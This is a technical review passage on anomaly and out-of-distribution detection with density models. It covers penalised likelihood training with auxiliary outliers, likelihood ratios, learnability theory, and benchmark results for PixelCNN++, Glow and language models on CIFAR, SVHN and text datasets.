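The CUBO is an upper bound on the log-likelihood, so pushing it down far enough on the outliers forces their likelihood down too. The ELBO of the in-distribution data minus $\gamma$ times the CUBO of the outliers is a lower bound on the whole objective, so training can safely maximize this difference instead.

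In practice the guarantee is weaker, because the expectation is estimated from a few samples of $z$. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so the estimate can fall below the true log-likelihood. Daniel and colleagues follow Dieng and colleagues in removing the logarithm and minimising $\exp(n \cdot \mathrm{CUBO})$. The estimate of this quantity is unbiased, so more samples only reduce its noise. Its gradient shrinks as the bound falls, so outliers with a very low bound hardly affect training, but the gradient can grow without limit as the bound rises. Daniel and colleagues still compute the value using logarithms for numerical stability.

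They made two more changes to get good results. First, both bounds share an encoder. In principle each bound needs its own, but a handful of anomalies is too few to train one. Sharing can make the bounds looser. Second, the CUBO updates only the encoder, which they found made training more stable and improved detection. Updating the decoder to lower the CUBO would train it to reconstruct outliers badly, which is not useful and can harm its reconstructions of normal images.

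The second change removes much of the reason for using an upper bound. The likelihood of a VAE depends on the prior and the decoder, but not on the encoder, so updating the encoder alone cannot lower the likelihood of any outlier. It can lower the ELBO, which Daniel and colleagues use as their detection score, but minimizing the CUBO does not guarantee this. With a fixed decoder and an unrestricted encoder, the exact CUBO is smallest when the encoder matches the posterior over $z$, which is also where the ELBO is highest. Daniel and colleagues describe the CUBO as pushing the encodings of outliers away from the prior. If that lowers the ELBO, it must be because the CUBO is estimated from few samples, because a Gaussian encoder cannot match the posterior, or because the decoder changes as it trains on normal data.

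Their second method, the dual-prior VAE, needs no upper bound. It uses a Gaussian prior centred at zero for normal data and one centred elsewhere for outliers. Training maximises the ELBO for both kinds of data, each with its own prior, and again does not update the decoder on outliers. The encoder learns to map known anomalies to a different region of latent space from normal data. The test-time score is the ELBO with the normal prior, which is low for any input that the encoder places far from zero.

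## What the penalised model estimates in theory

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum-likelihood training recovers the in-distribution density $p$. A penalty on auxiliary outliers can move the optimum away from $p$ wherever the outliers overlap with the in-distribution data. The new optimum depends on the penalty. The signed loss is the easiest to analyse because it gives every outlier the same weight.

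### The positive difference

Let $q$ be the density of the auxiliary outliers. Schmier and colleagues combine the two expectations in the signed loss into one integral:

$$L = -\int [p(x) - q(x)]\, \log p_\theta(x)\, dx.$$

Where $p > q$, raising the model's density lowers the loss. Where $q > p$, lowering the density lowers the loss, so the best model has no density there and all its probability goes to the region where $p > q$. Let $C$ be the integral of $p - q$ over that region. Dividing $p - q$ by $C$ gives a density that integrates to one, and the loss inside the region is $C$ times the cross-entropy between this density and the model's. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two are equal, so the best model is

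$$\bar p(x) = \frac{\max\{p(x) - q(x),\, 0\}}{C},$$

the normalised positive difference.

Suppose there are only five kinds of input. The table gives each kind's probability in the two sources, the positive difference, the likelihood ratio, and the probability that an input is in-distribution if both sources are equally common.

| Bin | $p$ | $q$ | Positive difference | Ratio $p/q$ | $p/(p+q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
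| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

$p - q$ is 0.4 in bin 1 and 0.1 in bin 2, so $C$ is 0.5 and the optimal model assigns these bins probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Bin 3 contains a fifth of the in-distribution data, but the optimal model gives it zero probability because auxiliary outliers are more common there. A detector based on this model therefore flags all the in-distribution data in bin 3.

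The same thing happens in a one-dimensional test by Schmier and colleagues. They trained a flow with a standard Gaussian as the in-distribution source and a wider Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(1, 2)$, as the auxiliary source, and the density it learned matched the positive difference. About 15% of the in-distribution data lies where $q > p$ if the 2 is a standard deviation, and about 20% if it is a variance.

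If the two sources do not overlap, $q$ is zero wherever $p$ is positive, so the positive difference is $p$, and the penalty and the likelihood term have the same optimum. The penalty can then only help training reach that optimum, for instance by correcting a model that has assigned density to the auxiliary outliers. The more the sources overlap, the less accurately the penalised model describes the in-distribution data.

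Without clamping, the signed loss has no lower bound, so the positive difference is optimal only in a weaker sense. If the probabilities of bins 3 and 4 are fixed at tiny values, the best model divides the remainder 4 to 1 between bins 1 and 2. Clamping the outlier term gives the loss a true minimum near the positive difference. For example, clamping at probability 0.01 puts the minimum at (0.792, 0.198, 0.01, 0, 0). Bin 3 stays at 0.01 because it contains in-distribution data, which would make the likelihood term infinite if the bin's probability were zero.

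### In-distribution data in the auxiliary set

A large collection of web images may well contain some in-distribution images. Schmier and colleagues show that this does not change the optimum of the signed loss. If a share $\mu$ of the auxiliary set comes from $q$ and the rest from $p$, its density is $q_{\text{new}} = (1-\mu)p + \mu q$, and

$$p - q_{\text{new}} = \mu\,(p - q).$$

The difference keeps its sign at every point and shrinks by the same factor, which normalisation removes. In the five-bin example with $\mu = 0.5$, the auxiliary probabilities become (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0). Subtracting them from $p$ leaves 0.2 and 0.05 in the first two bins, again a ratio of 4 to 1.

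This result describes the optimum, which is harder to estimate from a finite dataset when $\mu$ is small. At $\mu = 0.1$ the difference between the two sources is only a tenth as large, while the sampling noise in each minibatch is about the same. At $\mu = 0$ the difference is zero and the loss contains no information about the data.

The cancellation also requires equal weights on the two terms. With a weight $\gamma$ on the outliers, the model estimates the positive part of $p - \gamma q$. If $\gamma = 0.5$, bin 3 keeps 7% of the probability, and if $\gamma = 2$, only bin 1 has any left. Contamination then matters:

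$$p - \gamma q_{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \gamma(1-\mu)\big)\,p - \gamma\mu\, q.$$

For $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$ this is $0.75p - 0.25q$, so contamination has the same effect as reducing the weight from $1/2$ to $1/3$. For $\gamma = 2$ and $\mu = 0.5$ the coefficient of $p$ is zero, and the loss lowers the density of every auxiliary input without favouring any in-distribution input.

### Logistic training and the likelihood ratio

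A classifier can estimate the ratio $p/q$ without modelling either density. Let $D(x)$ be its estimated probability that $x$ is in-distribution, and train it on equal numbers of inputs from both sources with the usual logistic loss. At each $x$ the expected loss is proportional to

$$-p(x)\log D(x) - q(x)\log(1 - D(x)).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $D = p/(p+q)$, the last column of the table. The classifier's output before the sigmoid is then $\log(D/(1-D)) = \log(p/q)$. If one source supplies more training data, this value shifts by a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

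Steinwart and colleagues used this connection in 2005 to treat anomaly detection as classification against a reference distribution. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation uses it to fit a density $p_\theta$. In their method, $q$ is noise with a known density, the classifier's output has the form $\log p_\theta(x) - \log q(x)$, and $p_\theta$ equals $p$ at the optimum. Training against a second source therefore need not lead to the positive difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed in 2022 that training a classifier to separate in-distribution data from outliers is equivalent to several other formulations of outlier detection.

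The loss of Schirrmeister and colleagues has the same logistic form, but only for the outliers. In-distribution images get the ordinary likelihood term. To find its optimum, let $w(x)$ again be the derivative of the penalty with respect to an outlier's log-likelihood. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero, with the total probability fixed at one, gives

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{p(x) - w(x)\,q(x)}{\nu}$$

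wherever the model's density is positive, with $\nu$ a constant that makes it integrate to one. For the signed loss $w$ is always 1, and the formula gives the positive difference. In the logistic penalty, $w$ goes to zero as the model's density does, so the model keeps some density wherever there is in-distribution data. For the five bins, with $T = \lambda = 1$ and an exact reference model, the optimum is about (0.59, 0.26, 0.15, 0, 0). This lies between $p$ and the positive difference, and bin 3 keeps most of its probability.

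The margin loss also raises the weight of the in-distribution image in any pair separated by less than the margin. If $p$ already separates all pairs by the full margin, the penalty is zero and the optimum remains $p$.

### How the difference and the ratio rank images

The positive difference and the likelihood ratio agree on which inputs are more typical of the auxiliary set, since $p - q$ is negative exactly where $p/q$ is below one. They can rank the other inputs differently. If a smooth image has $p = 1000$ and $q = 500$ in some unit, and a busy one has $p = 10$ and $q = 0.01$, the difference is about 50 times larger for the smooth image, but the ratio is 500 times larger for the busy one.

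In pixel space, a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is a factor of about 1.8 billion in the density of a 32 × 32 colour image. So unless $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal at an image, either $p - q$ equals $p$ to nine digits or the positive difference is zero. The positive difference is therefore essentially $p$ set to zero wherever $q$ is larger, then rescaled. Among the remaining images, smooth ones still have higher density than busy ones if they did under $p$.

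Schmier and colleagues give a decomposition that leads to the same conclusion. They split an image into semantic content $s$ and low-level features $f$, and suppose that the distribution of $f$ given $s$ is the same for all natural images. They call this a strong assumption and use it only for intuition. Then

$$p(x) - q(x) = p(f \mid s)\,\big(p(s) - q(s)\big), \qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

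The low-level factor cancels in the ratio but remains in the difference. Schmier and colleagues nevertheless list reduced influence of low-level features as an advantage of their method. This is true for content more common in the auxiliary set, which scores zero however smooth the image is. For other content, the low-level factor still has its full effect, which they consider useful because an image with familiar content but strange low-level features is also an anomaly.

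### Outliers absent from both sets

Bin 5 stands for kinds of outlier that occur in neither the in-distribution data nor the auxiliary set. The true ratio there is 0/0, so the estimated ratio depends entirely on errors in the fitted models. If the in-distribution model assigns bin 5 a probability of 0.001 and the auxiliary model assigns it 0.0001, the estimated ratio is 10 and bin 5 looks more in-distribution than bin 1. If the two probabilities are swapped, the ratio is 0.1. A classifier trained on the two sources has the same problem, because no training input falls in bin 5 and its predictions there don't affect its loss.

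An exact ratio can also fail far from the data. Let $p$ and $q$ be two-dimensional Gaussians with unit variance, with $p$ centred at (1, 1) and $q$ at the origin. Then $\log(p/q) = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is 1 at the centre of the in-distribution data and 19 at (10, 10), where there is almost no data from either source. Schmier and colleagues trained separate flows on two Gaussians with these centres and found the highest ratio far from both.

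In their account, the positive difference avoids this because subtracting two tiny numbers gives a tiny number. In bin 5, for example, leaks of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009. They also argue that because the learned density is normalised, inputs outside both sources get almost no density, so the model reliably detects them as outliers. In their two-dimensional test, the flow trained with the signed loss gave high density only to the in-distribution data.

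The penalised model, however, is a single network, not a difference between two estimates, and its loss contains no term for bin 5. Only normalisation can keep probability out of that bin, and away from the optimum it has less effect than one might expect. Suppose training has reached the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05, 0). Moving half of the probability in each of the first four bins into bin 5 gives (0.35, 0.1, 0.025, 0.025, 0.5), and the signed loss stays at −1.19. The log-likelihood of every training input falls by $\log 2$, which raises the in-distribution term by as much as it lowers the outlier term. The same holds for any share $m$ moved into bin 5 and any model with a finite loss, because $p - q$ integrates to zero.

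Putting probability in bin 5 raises the loss only if bins 3 and 4 are held fixed, as in the derivation of the positive difference, because the probability must then come from bins 1 and 2. Clamping has a similar effect. Once the density of every auxiliary outlier is below the limit, lowering it further does not reduce the loss, and moving a share $m$ of the probability into bin 5 raises the loss by $-\log(1-m)$ nats, as in ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

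Putting 1% of the probability in bin 5 raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but it can give the bin a high density if the bin is small. If bin 5 has a millionth of the volume of bin 1, its density would be over 12,000 times that of bin 1. In 3,072 dimensions the ratio of volumes can be far more extreme, so a model could be very close to the optimal loss and still give a kind of outlier absent from training a higher density than all in-distribution data. Normalisation guarantees zero density in bin 5 only at the exact optimum.

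### Moving density onto chosen outliers

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that a density can be made arbitrarily high at any finite set of outliers without changing at the training points. They do this by constructing such a density, $p'$. Let $p$ be the original density, $u$ its upper bound and $c > 0$ the density wanted at the outliers.

Under $p$, a ball of radius $r$ around each training point has probability at most $u$ times its volume, so for small enough $r$ all the balls together contain at most half of the probability. The density $p'$ equals $p$ inside these balls, spreads the remaining probability, at least one half, evenly over small balls around the outliers with a total volume of $1/(2c)$, and is zero everywhere else. Its value around the outliers is therefore at least $\tfrac12 \div \tfrac{1}{2c} = c$. No outlier can be a training point, and the balls must be small enough not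 to overlap.

The same construction works for a penalised objective. If we put small balls around the auxiliary outliers as well as the training images, $p'$ keeps the old values at both. The margin, logistic and signed losses depend on the model only through its density at these points, so none of them changes. Yet $p'$ can still give any finite set of new outliers arbitrarily high density. The only difference is that it can no longer give the auxiliary outliers high density.

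Digital images have probabilities instead of densities, so no outlier can have a probability above one, but this limit is too loose to help much. A CIFAR-10 image at 3.464 bits per dimension has a probability of about $2^{-10641}$. All the training images and auxiliary outliers together therefore take up a negligible share of the total probability, and a model could divide nearly all the rest among 10,000 chosen outliers, each at about 13 bits for the whole image.

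The proposition allows any density, including one with isolated spikes, whereas a trained network's density varies more smoothly. If its log density changes by at most $K$ nats per unit of distance, an outlier at distance $d$ from an auxiliary image can exceed that image's log density by at most $Kd$. So a penalty restricts the density of sufficiently similar outliers. For distant outliers, the bound is too loose to be useful, and their density depends on the network's inductive bias. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces, SVHN images still had likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10 images.

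### Why a perfect density may not rank outliers

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even if training recovered the exact density $p$, it may not identify outliers, because its values depend on how the data are represented. An invertible change of representation $f$ divides the density of each object by a volume factor, of the same kind that appears in a flow's likelihood, so stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises it. Suppose $p$ is 1.8 between 0 and 0.5 and 0.2 between 0.5 and 1, so the lower half contains 90% of the data. If $f$ stretches the lower half by a factor of 18 and leaves the length of the upper half unchanged, the densities become 0.1 and 0.2. The objects and their probabilities are the same, but the rarer objects now have the higher density and would be rated more normal.

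Le Lan and Dinh prove that this is possible for practically any ranking. For any positive density on a convex space and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous invertible map that changes only one coordinate makes each point's density equal its score. Another map makes the density uniform, so it no longer ranks the points. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of one normal point and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that a representation has a standard Gaussian distribution, as a flow's latent space should, is therefore not enough to identify the outliers.

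Another example uses ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all of 15,625 pixels are in a range of near-black shades, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy such a small volume of colour space that their density equals that of the near-black ones. A person looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but scoring by exact density would flag only the grey ones.

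The argument assumes that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same result in every continuous invertible representation. One can object that pixels are a reasonable representation for judging pictures. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose input features to mislead a detector, but note that camera settings, image processing and downsampling have already transformed the pixels in ways unrelated to the task. The mathematics also does not carry over directly to discrete data, because relabelling images does not change their probabilities. For discrete data, they point instead to arbitrary choices in the discretisation, such as how a language model splits text into tokens.

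Another reply concerns the assumption that $p$ is positive everywhere. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that small errors in density estimation can cause the failures even if the outliers and the in-distribution data do not overlap. With no overlap, the exact $p$ is zero at every outlier in every representation. In the identity from Kim and Yoon, $D_{KL}(Q \| p_\theta)$ is then infinite for a perfect model, so no difference in entropy can outweigh it, and the likelihood failure would be entirely due to model error.

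Le Lan and Dinh respond that even the slightest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 or SVHN makes both densities positive everywhere, and they advise scepticism about complete separation. Both arguments are valid under their own assumptions. The difference is small for detectors in use, because a flow with a Gaussian latent space never outputs a density of exactly zero. It must rank outliers by small positive densities, which do depend on the representation.

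The ratio of two densities does not depend on the representation of the data, because changing the representation multiplies $p$ and $q$ by the same volume factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios partly for this reason, although a ratio requires a guess about how anomalies are distributed. They note that Bishop's original density test is also a ratio, with a uniform distribution as the guess. An auxiliary outlier set makes that guess explicit. The positive difference is only partly independent of the representation. The region where it is zero stays the same, but its values elsewhere change with the volume factor, as $p$ does.

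### Limits on learning to detect unknown outliers

The argument about representation concerns one way of scoring inputs. Fang and colleagues, extending their 2022 conference paper, use learning theory to study whether any algorithm can detect outliers from a source it has never seen. Their learner gets $n$ in-distribution examples and must work for every pair of in-distribution and outlier sources in some class. They call detection learnable if, as $n$ grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest error its family of detectors can achieve, at a single rate that holds for all pairs.

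If the class contains all pairs, detection is not learnable for any family that can both accept and reject some input, because the in-distribution data and the outliers can overlap. Suppose the test outliers follow $q$ in the five-bin example. The best detector accepts bin 3 if 1% of test inputs are outliers but rejects it if 90% are. The in-distribution data are the same in both cases, so a learner cannot use them to determine whether to accept bin 3. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on how common outliers are.

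Ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable for most practical detectors. Fang and colleagues show that there is a fully connected architecture that makes detection learnable in the class of all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $2^{24576}$ possible 32 × 32 colour images with eight bits per value. The theorem for finite input spaces requires a family of detectors that contains almost every possible labelling of the inputs, so meeting the condition offers little practical reassurance.

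Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which negative results remain under a weaker, non-uniform requirement. The number of examples the learner needs may depend on the particular pair of sources, as long as the learner eventually stops with a good detector. Detection is still impossible for the class of all non-overlapping pairs in continuous space, even with no restriction on the detectors, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs that disagree about inputs outside the sample. This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

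Stronger assumptions give positive results:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform version | One sample size for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers lie more than a distance $\tau$ from in-distribution data | Learnable | Learnable if the in-distribution region has bounded size |
| One of the two densities varies smoothly (Hölder continuity) | Learnable | Learnable if the in-distribution region has bounded size |
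| The in-distribution region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The region is convex and the data have a density | Learnable | Not learnable, even with bounded size |

For sources separated by $\tau$, the learner of Garov and Chaudhuri accepts exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of a training example, since these are the inputs that no pair of sources compatible with the sample could produce as outliers. This works in principle, but the number of examples needed to cover a region with balls of fixed radius can grow exponentially with the dimension. Fang and colleagues similarly find that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds for separated sources in a bounded space. They expect more difficulty with similar datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which may overlap, and leave the theory of that case open.

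These theorems are about learners without auxiliary outliers. Fang and colleagues exclude outlier exposure because they consider access to outliers a strong assumption, although they note that outlier exposure performs much better. But the impossibility result of Garov and Chaudhuri extends to an auxiliary set unrelated to the test outliers, because their definition lets the learner use its own random numbers. If samples from a fixed source $q$ could make an impossible problem learnable, a learner could generate those samples itself and solve the problem without being given any. The auxiliary set can therefore help only through some relation between $q$ and the test outliers.

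One such relation is that the test outliers have a density $r$ with $r(x) \le B\,q(x)$ everywhere for some number $B$. A detector that misses a share $\varepsilon$ of the auxiliary source then misses at most $B\varepsilon$ of the test outliers, because the integral of $r$ over the accepted region is at most $B$ times that of $q$. If one in a hundred auxiliary images is a house number, drawn from the same source as the test images, $B$ is 100, so a detector that misses 0.1% of the auxiliary source misses at most 10% of the house numbers. If the auxiliary source never produces a certain kind of outlier, no finite $B$ exists for that kind and there is no guarantee.

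## Benchmark results for autoregressive models and flows

No theory guarantees that the penalty works on kinds of outlier missing from the auxiliary set, so researchers have to test whether it does. They usually train a density model on one dataset, with and without the penalty, and measure how well its likelihood separates new in-distribution data from several other datasets. In the main results for autoregressive models and flows, which date from 2018 to 2022, the penalty gives large gains over plain likelihood but often much smaller gains over detectors that use the auxiliary images in another way or start from good image features.

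### PixelCNN++ with Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it with the margin loss on 80 Million Tiny Images. They then used bits per pixel as the outlier score to compare CIFAR-10 test images with eight kinds of outlier, with one outlier for every five test images. Three kinds were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise and blobs, which are computer-generated shapes with sharp edges. The other five were image datasets, including Places365 and LSUN, which both contain photographs of scenes.

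| Test outliers | AUROC, no penalty | AUROC, margin loss | FPR95, no penalty | FPR95, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rademacher noise | 44.2% | 56.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% |
| Blobs | 93.2% | 99.5% | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| SVHN | 15.8% | 75.8% | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| Places365 | 74.8% | 89.3% | 86.1% | 50.3% |
| LSUN | 76.4% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 43.2% |
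| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 65.8% | 83.7% | 66.6% | 46.4% |

SVHN's AUROC rises by 60 points, which accounts for 7.5 points of the 17.9-point rise in mean AUROC. Over the other seven test sets, the mean rises from 72.9% to 84.8%.

The penalised model still gives some SVHN house-number images high likelihoods. Its FPR95 on SVHN is 86.9%, so one SVHN image in twenty has a higher likelihood than about 87% of the CIFAR-10 images. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the average share of real outliers among the flagged images as the threshold loosens, rose from 9.7% to 60.0%. Guessing would score about 17%. The penalty therefore seems to have pushed a large group of other SVHN images well below CIFAR-10 in likelihood.

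CIFAR-100 remains difficult, with an AUROC of 68.5%. Its classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10, but some are similar. For example, CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has cars and trucks.

The AUROC for Rademacher noise rose only to 56.5%, even though the noise looks nothing like a photograph. The threshold that detects 95% of the noise images flags only half of the CIFAR-10 images, so the noise images appear to have nearly the same likelihood as each other, around the middle of the CIFAR-10 range. The choice of auxiliary images cannot fully explain this failure. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on Tiny Images and used its highest class probability to detect outliers, and its AUROC on the same noise rose from 79.9% to 99.8%.

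That classifier was also better on SVHN (98.4%) and CIFAR-100 (93.3%), and its mean over the eight test sets was 97.8%. However, it was trained with the CIFAR-10 class labels and PixelCNN++ was not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a likelihood. The classifier scores are averages of ten runs, while Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention repeated runs for PixelCNN++.

### Language models exposed to WikiText-2

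For text, Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on the Penn Treebank and fine-tuned them towards uniform predictions on WikiText-2. The test outliers came from the English Web Treebank, which contains Yahoo! Answers, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and weblogs. The outlier score was the number of bits per word or per character in a sequence. They reported FPR90, which is like FPR95 except that the threshold catches 90% of the outliers.

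| Test outliers | Word model, AUROC before and after | Character model, AUROC before and after | Character model, FPR90 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 81.4%, 98.0% | 82.1%, 89.6% | 96.9%, 49.9% |
| Emails | 78.1%, 99.6% | 80.6%, 88.6% | 99.5%, 90.6% |
| Newsgroups | 77.8%, 99.5% | 75.2%, 85.0% | 99.8%, 99.4% |
| Reviews | 88.0%, 98.9% | 80.8%, 89.0% | 99.0%, 74.6% |
| Weblogs | 80.7%, 99.9% | 68.9%, 79.2% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
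| Mean | 81.2%, 99.2% | 77.5%, 86.3% | 99.0%, 82.9% |

The published mean for the last column is 89.4%, but the five entries average 82.9%.

The word model became almost perfect on all five test sets, and its mean FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. The character model improved much less on the same texts. On weblogs its FPR90 stayed at 100% after fine-tuning, so about a tenth of the weblog sequences are still at least as likely under the model as practically every Penn Treebank sequence. Its AUROC on weblogs therefore cannot go much above 90%, however well it ranks the rest. Rows of repeated punctuation could be the cause, since they are easy to predict, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not examine the sequences.

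Part of the gap between the two models may come from sequence length. The word model scores 70 words at a time, while the character model scores 150 characters, or only about 25 to 30 words. The word model may also have learned surface differences between the Penn Treebank and other text. Hendrycks and colleagues describe cleaning WikiText-2 only for the character model. If WikiText-2 and the web texts share formatting that the Penn Treebank lacks, the word model could detect the test outliers from that formatting alone.

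### The likelihood-ratio baseline

A broad image collection can also help without any penalty. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one model on one million random Tiny Images and another on the in-distribution data, then scored each image by the difference between the two log-likelihoods. They used Glow and a slightly smaller PixelCNN++. Each in-distribution model started from the weights of the Tiny Images model, and the scores are averages over three random seeds.

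| In-distribution data, test outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 8.8% | 93.9% | 12.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 66.8% | 51.7% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 69.3% | 89.2% | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 10.3% | 87.4% | 13.7% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 52.8% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
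| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 66.3% | 81.0% | 71.7% | 87.6% |

When SVHN was the in-distribution dataset, plain likelihood scored above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and LSUN, and the ratio scored 100.0%. Across all nine dataset pairs, the ratio raised the mean AUROC from 61.3% to 85.7% for Glow and from 63.2% to 87.0% for PixelCNN++.

The ratio detects SVHN outliers almost perfectly, even though the in-distribution model was not trained to lower the likelihood of outliers. This fits the explanation that the likelihood failure comes from low-level features, which both models score almost identically. The ratio hardly helps when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 is the outlier dataset, where smoothness does not distinguish the two.

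The two models in the ratio need to make similar errors. When Schirrmeister and colleagues divided the Glow likelihood by that of a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, the mean AUROC fell to 53.2%, below that of plain likelihood, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 16.6%. PixelCNN++ assigns much higher likelihoods than Glow to CIFAR images, but its advantage is smaller on SVHN, so the division made CIFAR images look more anomalous than house numbers. Dividing the PixelCNN++ likelihood by that of a Glow reference still gave a mean AUROC of 86.2%.

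They also tried a PNG compressor as the reference, using the compressed file size in place of a likelihood from a second model. The mean scores were 73.0% for Glow and 76.3% for PixelCNN++. This helped on CIFAR-10 but lowered scores where plain likelihood had worked well. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the Glow score fell from 98.3% to 74.4%.

Ren and colleagues used a likelihood ratio in 2019, with a reference model trained on noisy copies of the in-distribution images instead of a broader collection. Schirrmeister and colleagues cite an AUROC of 93.1% for this method on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, close to the 93.9% for Glow with Tiny Images. So a good score on this well-known pair of datasets does not require images from another source.

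The choice of the broad collection mattered more for medical images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on one type of magnetic resonance scan from the BRATS dataset and used three other types as outliers. Plain likelihood scored 53.3%. A likelihood ratio scored 68.3% when the reference model was trained on Tiny Images and 78.3% when it was trained on all the scan types. The latter is a more informed baseline because its training data included the types of outlier used in the test.

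### Penalised Glow models

Schirrmeister and colleagues then trained the in-distribution Glow with a penalty on Tiny Images, using either the margin loss or their own logistic loss. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the AUROCs were:

| Test outliers and score | No penalty | Margin loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, likelihood | 8.8% | 84.2% | 95.5% |
| SVHN, ratio | 93.9% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
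| CIFAR-100, likelihood | 51.7% | 72.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ratio | 66.8% | 71.1% | 84.5% |
| LSUN, likelihood | 69.3% | 82.0% | 94.9% |
| LSUN, ratio | 89.2% | 75.7% | 94.1% |

The unpenalised ratio is the fairest baseline for the penalty because both use the same auxiliary images. On SVHN, the penalised model's likelihood scores 95.5%, which is 87 points above plain likelihood but less than 2 points above the ratio. Its advantage over the ratio is about 6 points on LSUN and 18 on CIFAR-100. So the penalty helps most with outliers that share low-level features with the in-distribution data but differ in content. These outliers also most resemble the auxiliary images, so the gain is little evidence of how the penalty performs on more distant outliers.

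After training with the logistic loss, the likelihood and the ratio give almost the same scores, except for a 3-point difference on SVHN, so a user could drop the reference model at test time.

The log-likelihood from the last scale of Glow is another alternative that needs no reference model, although the Glow in this experiment started from weights trained on Tiny Images. Without any penalty, this log-likelihood scored 92.9% on SVHN, 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and 82.8% on LSUN. The logistic loss raised these scores to 96.4%, 85.4% and 95.1%. With that loss, it also scored 96.6% on celebrity faces and 90.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

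The margin loss did worse than the logistic loss in every comparison, and on LSUN it lowered the ratio's score by more than 13 points. Differences in training length and tuning weaken this evidence against the margin loss. The margin loss's detection scores dropped late in long training runs, and Schirrmeister and colleagues trained for 250 epochs, while Hendrycks and colleagues had stopped after two epochs of fine-tuning. Schirrmeister and colleagues also chose the temperature and weight of their own loss by a short manual search for the best detection on CIFAR-10 training data, and they describe no similar search for the margin loss.

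They say their margin-loss results already substantially outperform those published for PixelCNN++. This is true for SVHN (84.2% against 75.8%) and to a lesser degree for CIFAR-100 (72.3% against 68.5%), but on LSUN PixelCNN++ was better by likelihood (90.9% against 82.0%).

### Why CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10

Most of the penalty's advantage disappears when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset. In the experiments of Schirrmeister and colleagues, the ratio with the logistic loss scored 82.2% on SVHN, 59.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on LSUN, compared with 87.4%, 52.8% and 81.0% without the penalty. The mean is only about one point higher with the penalty, and the SVHN score is lower, although the penalised SVHN score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over the three seeds.

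Applying the penalty in both directions, so that the Tiny Images model also learned to assign low likelihood to the in-distribution images, improved these results slightly. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, this gave 62.5%, and the last scale of Glow gave 61.9%. The reverse task scored about 85%. The standard deviations for these two tasks are below one point, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the gap.

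A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 is much closer to the auxiliary set. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe it as the most diverse of their datasets and the most similar to Tiny Images. If the two datasets overlap heavily, the penalty lowers the likelihood of the same kinds of images for which the ordinary training loss raises it, and little remains to distinguish CIFAR-100 from other small photographs. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and covers a narrower part of Tiny Images.

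The weak result is probably not specific to density models, because classifiers have trouble with this task too. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 classifier on Tiny Images, its AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 31 points on the other seven test sets.

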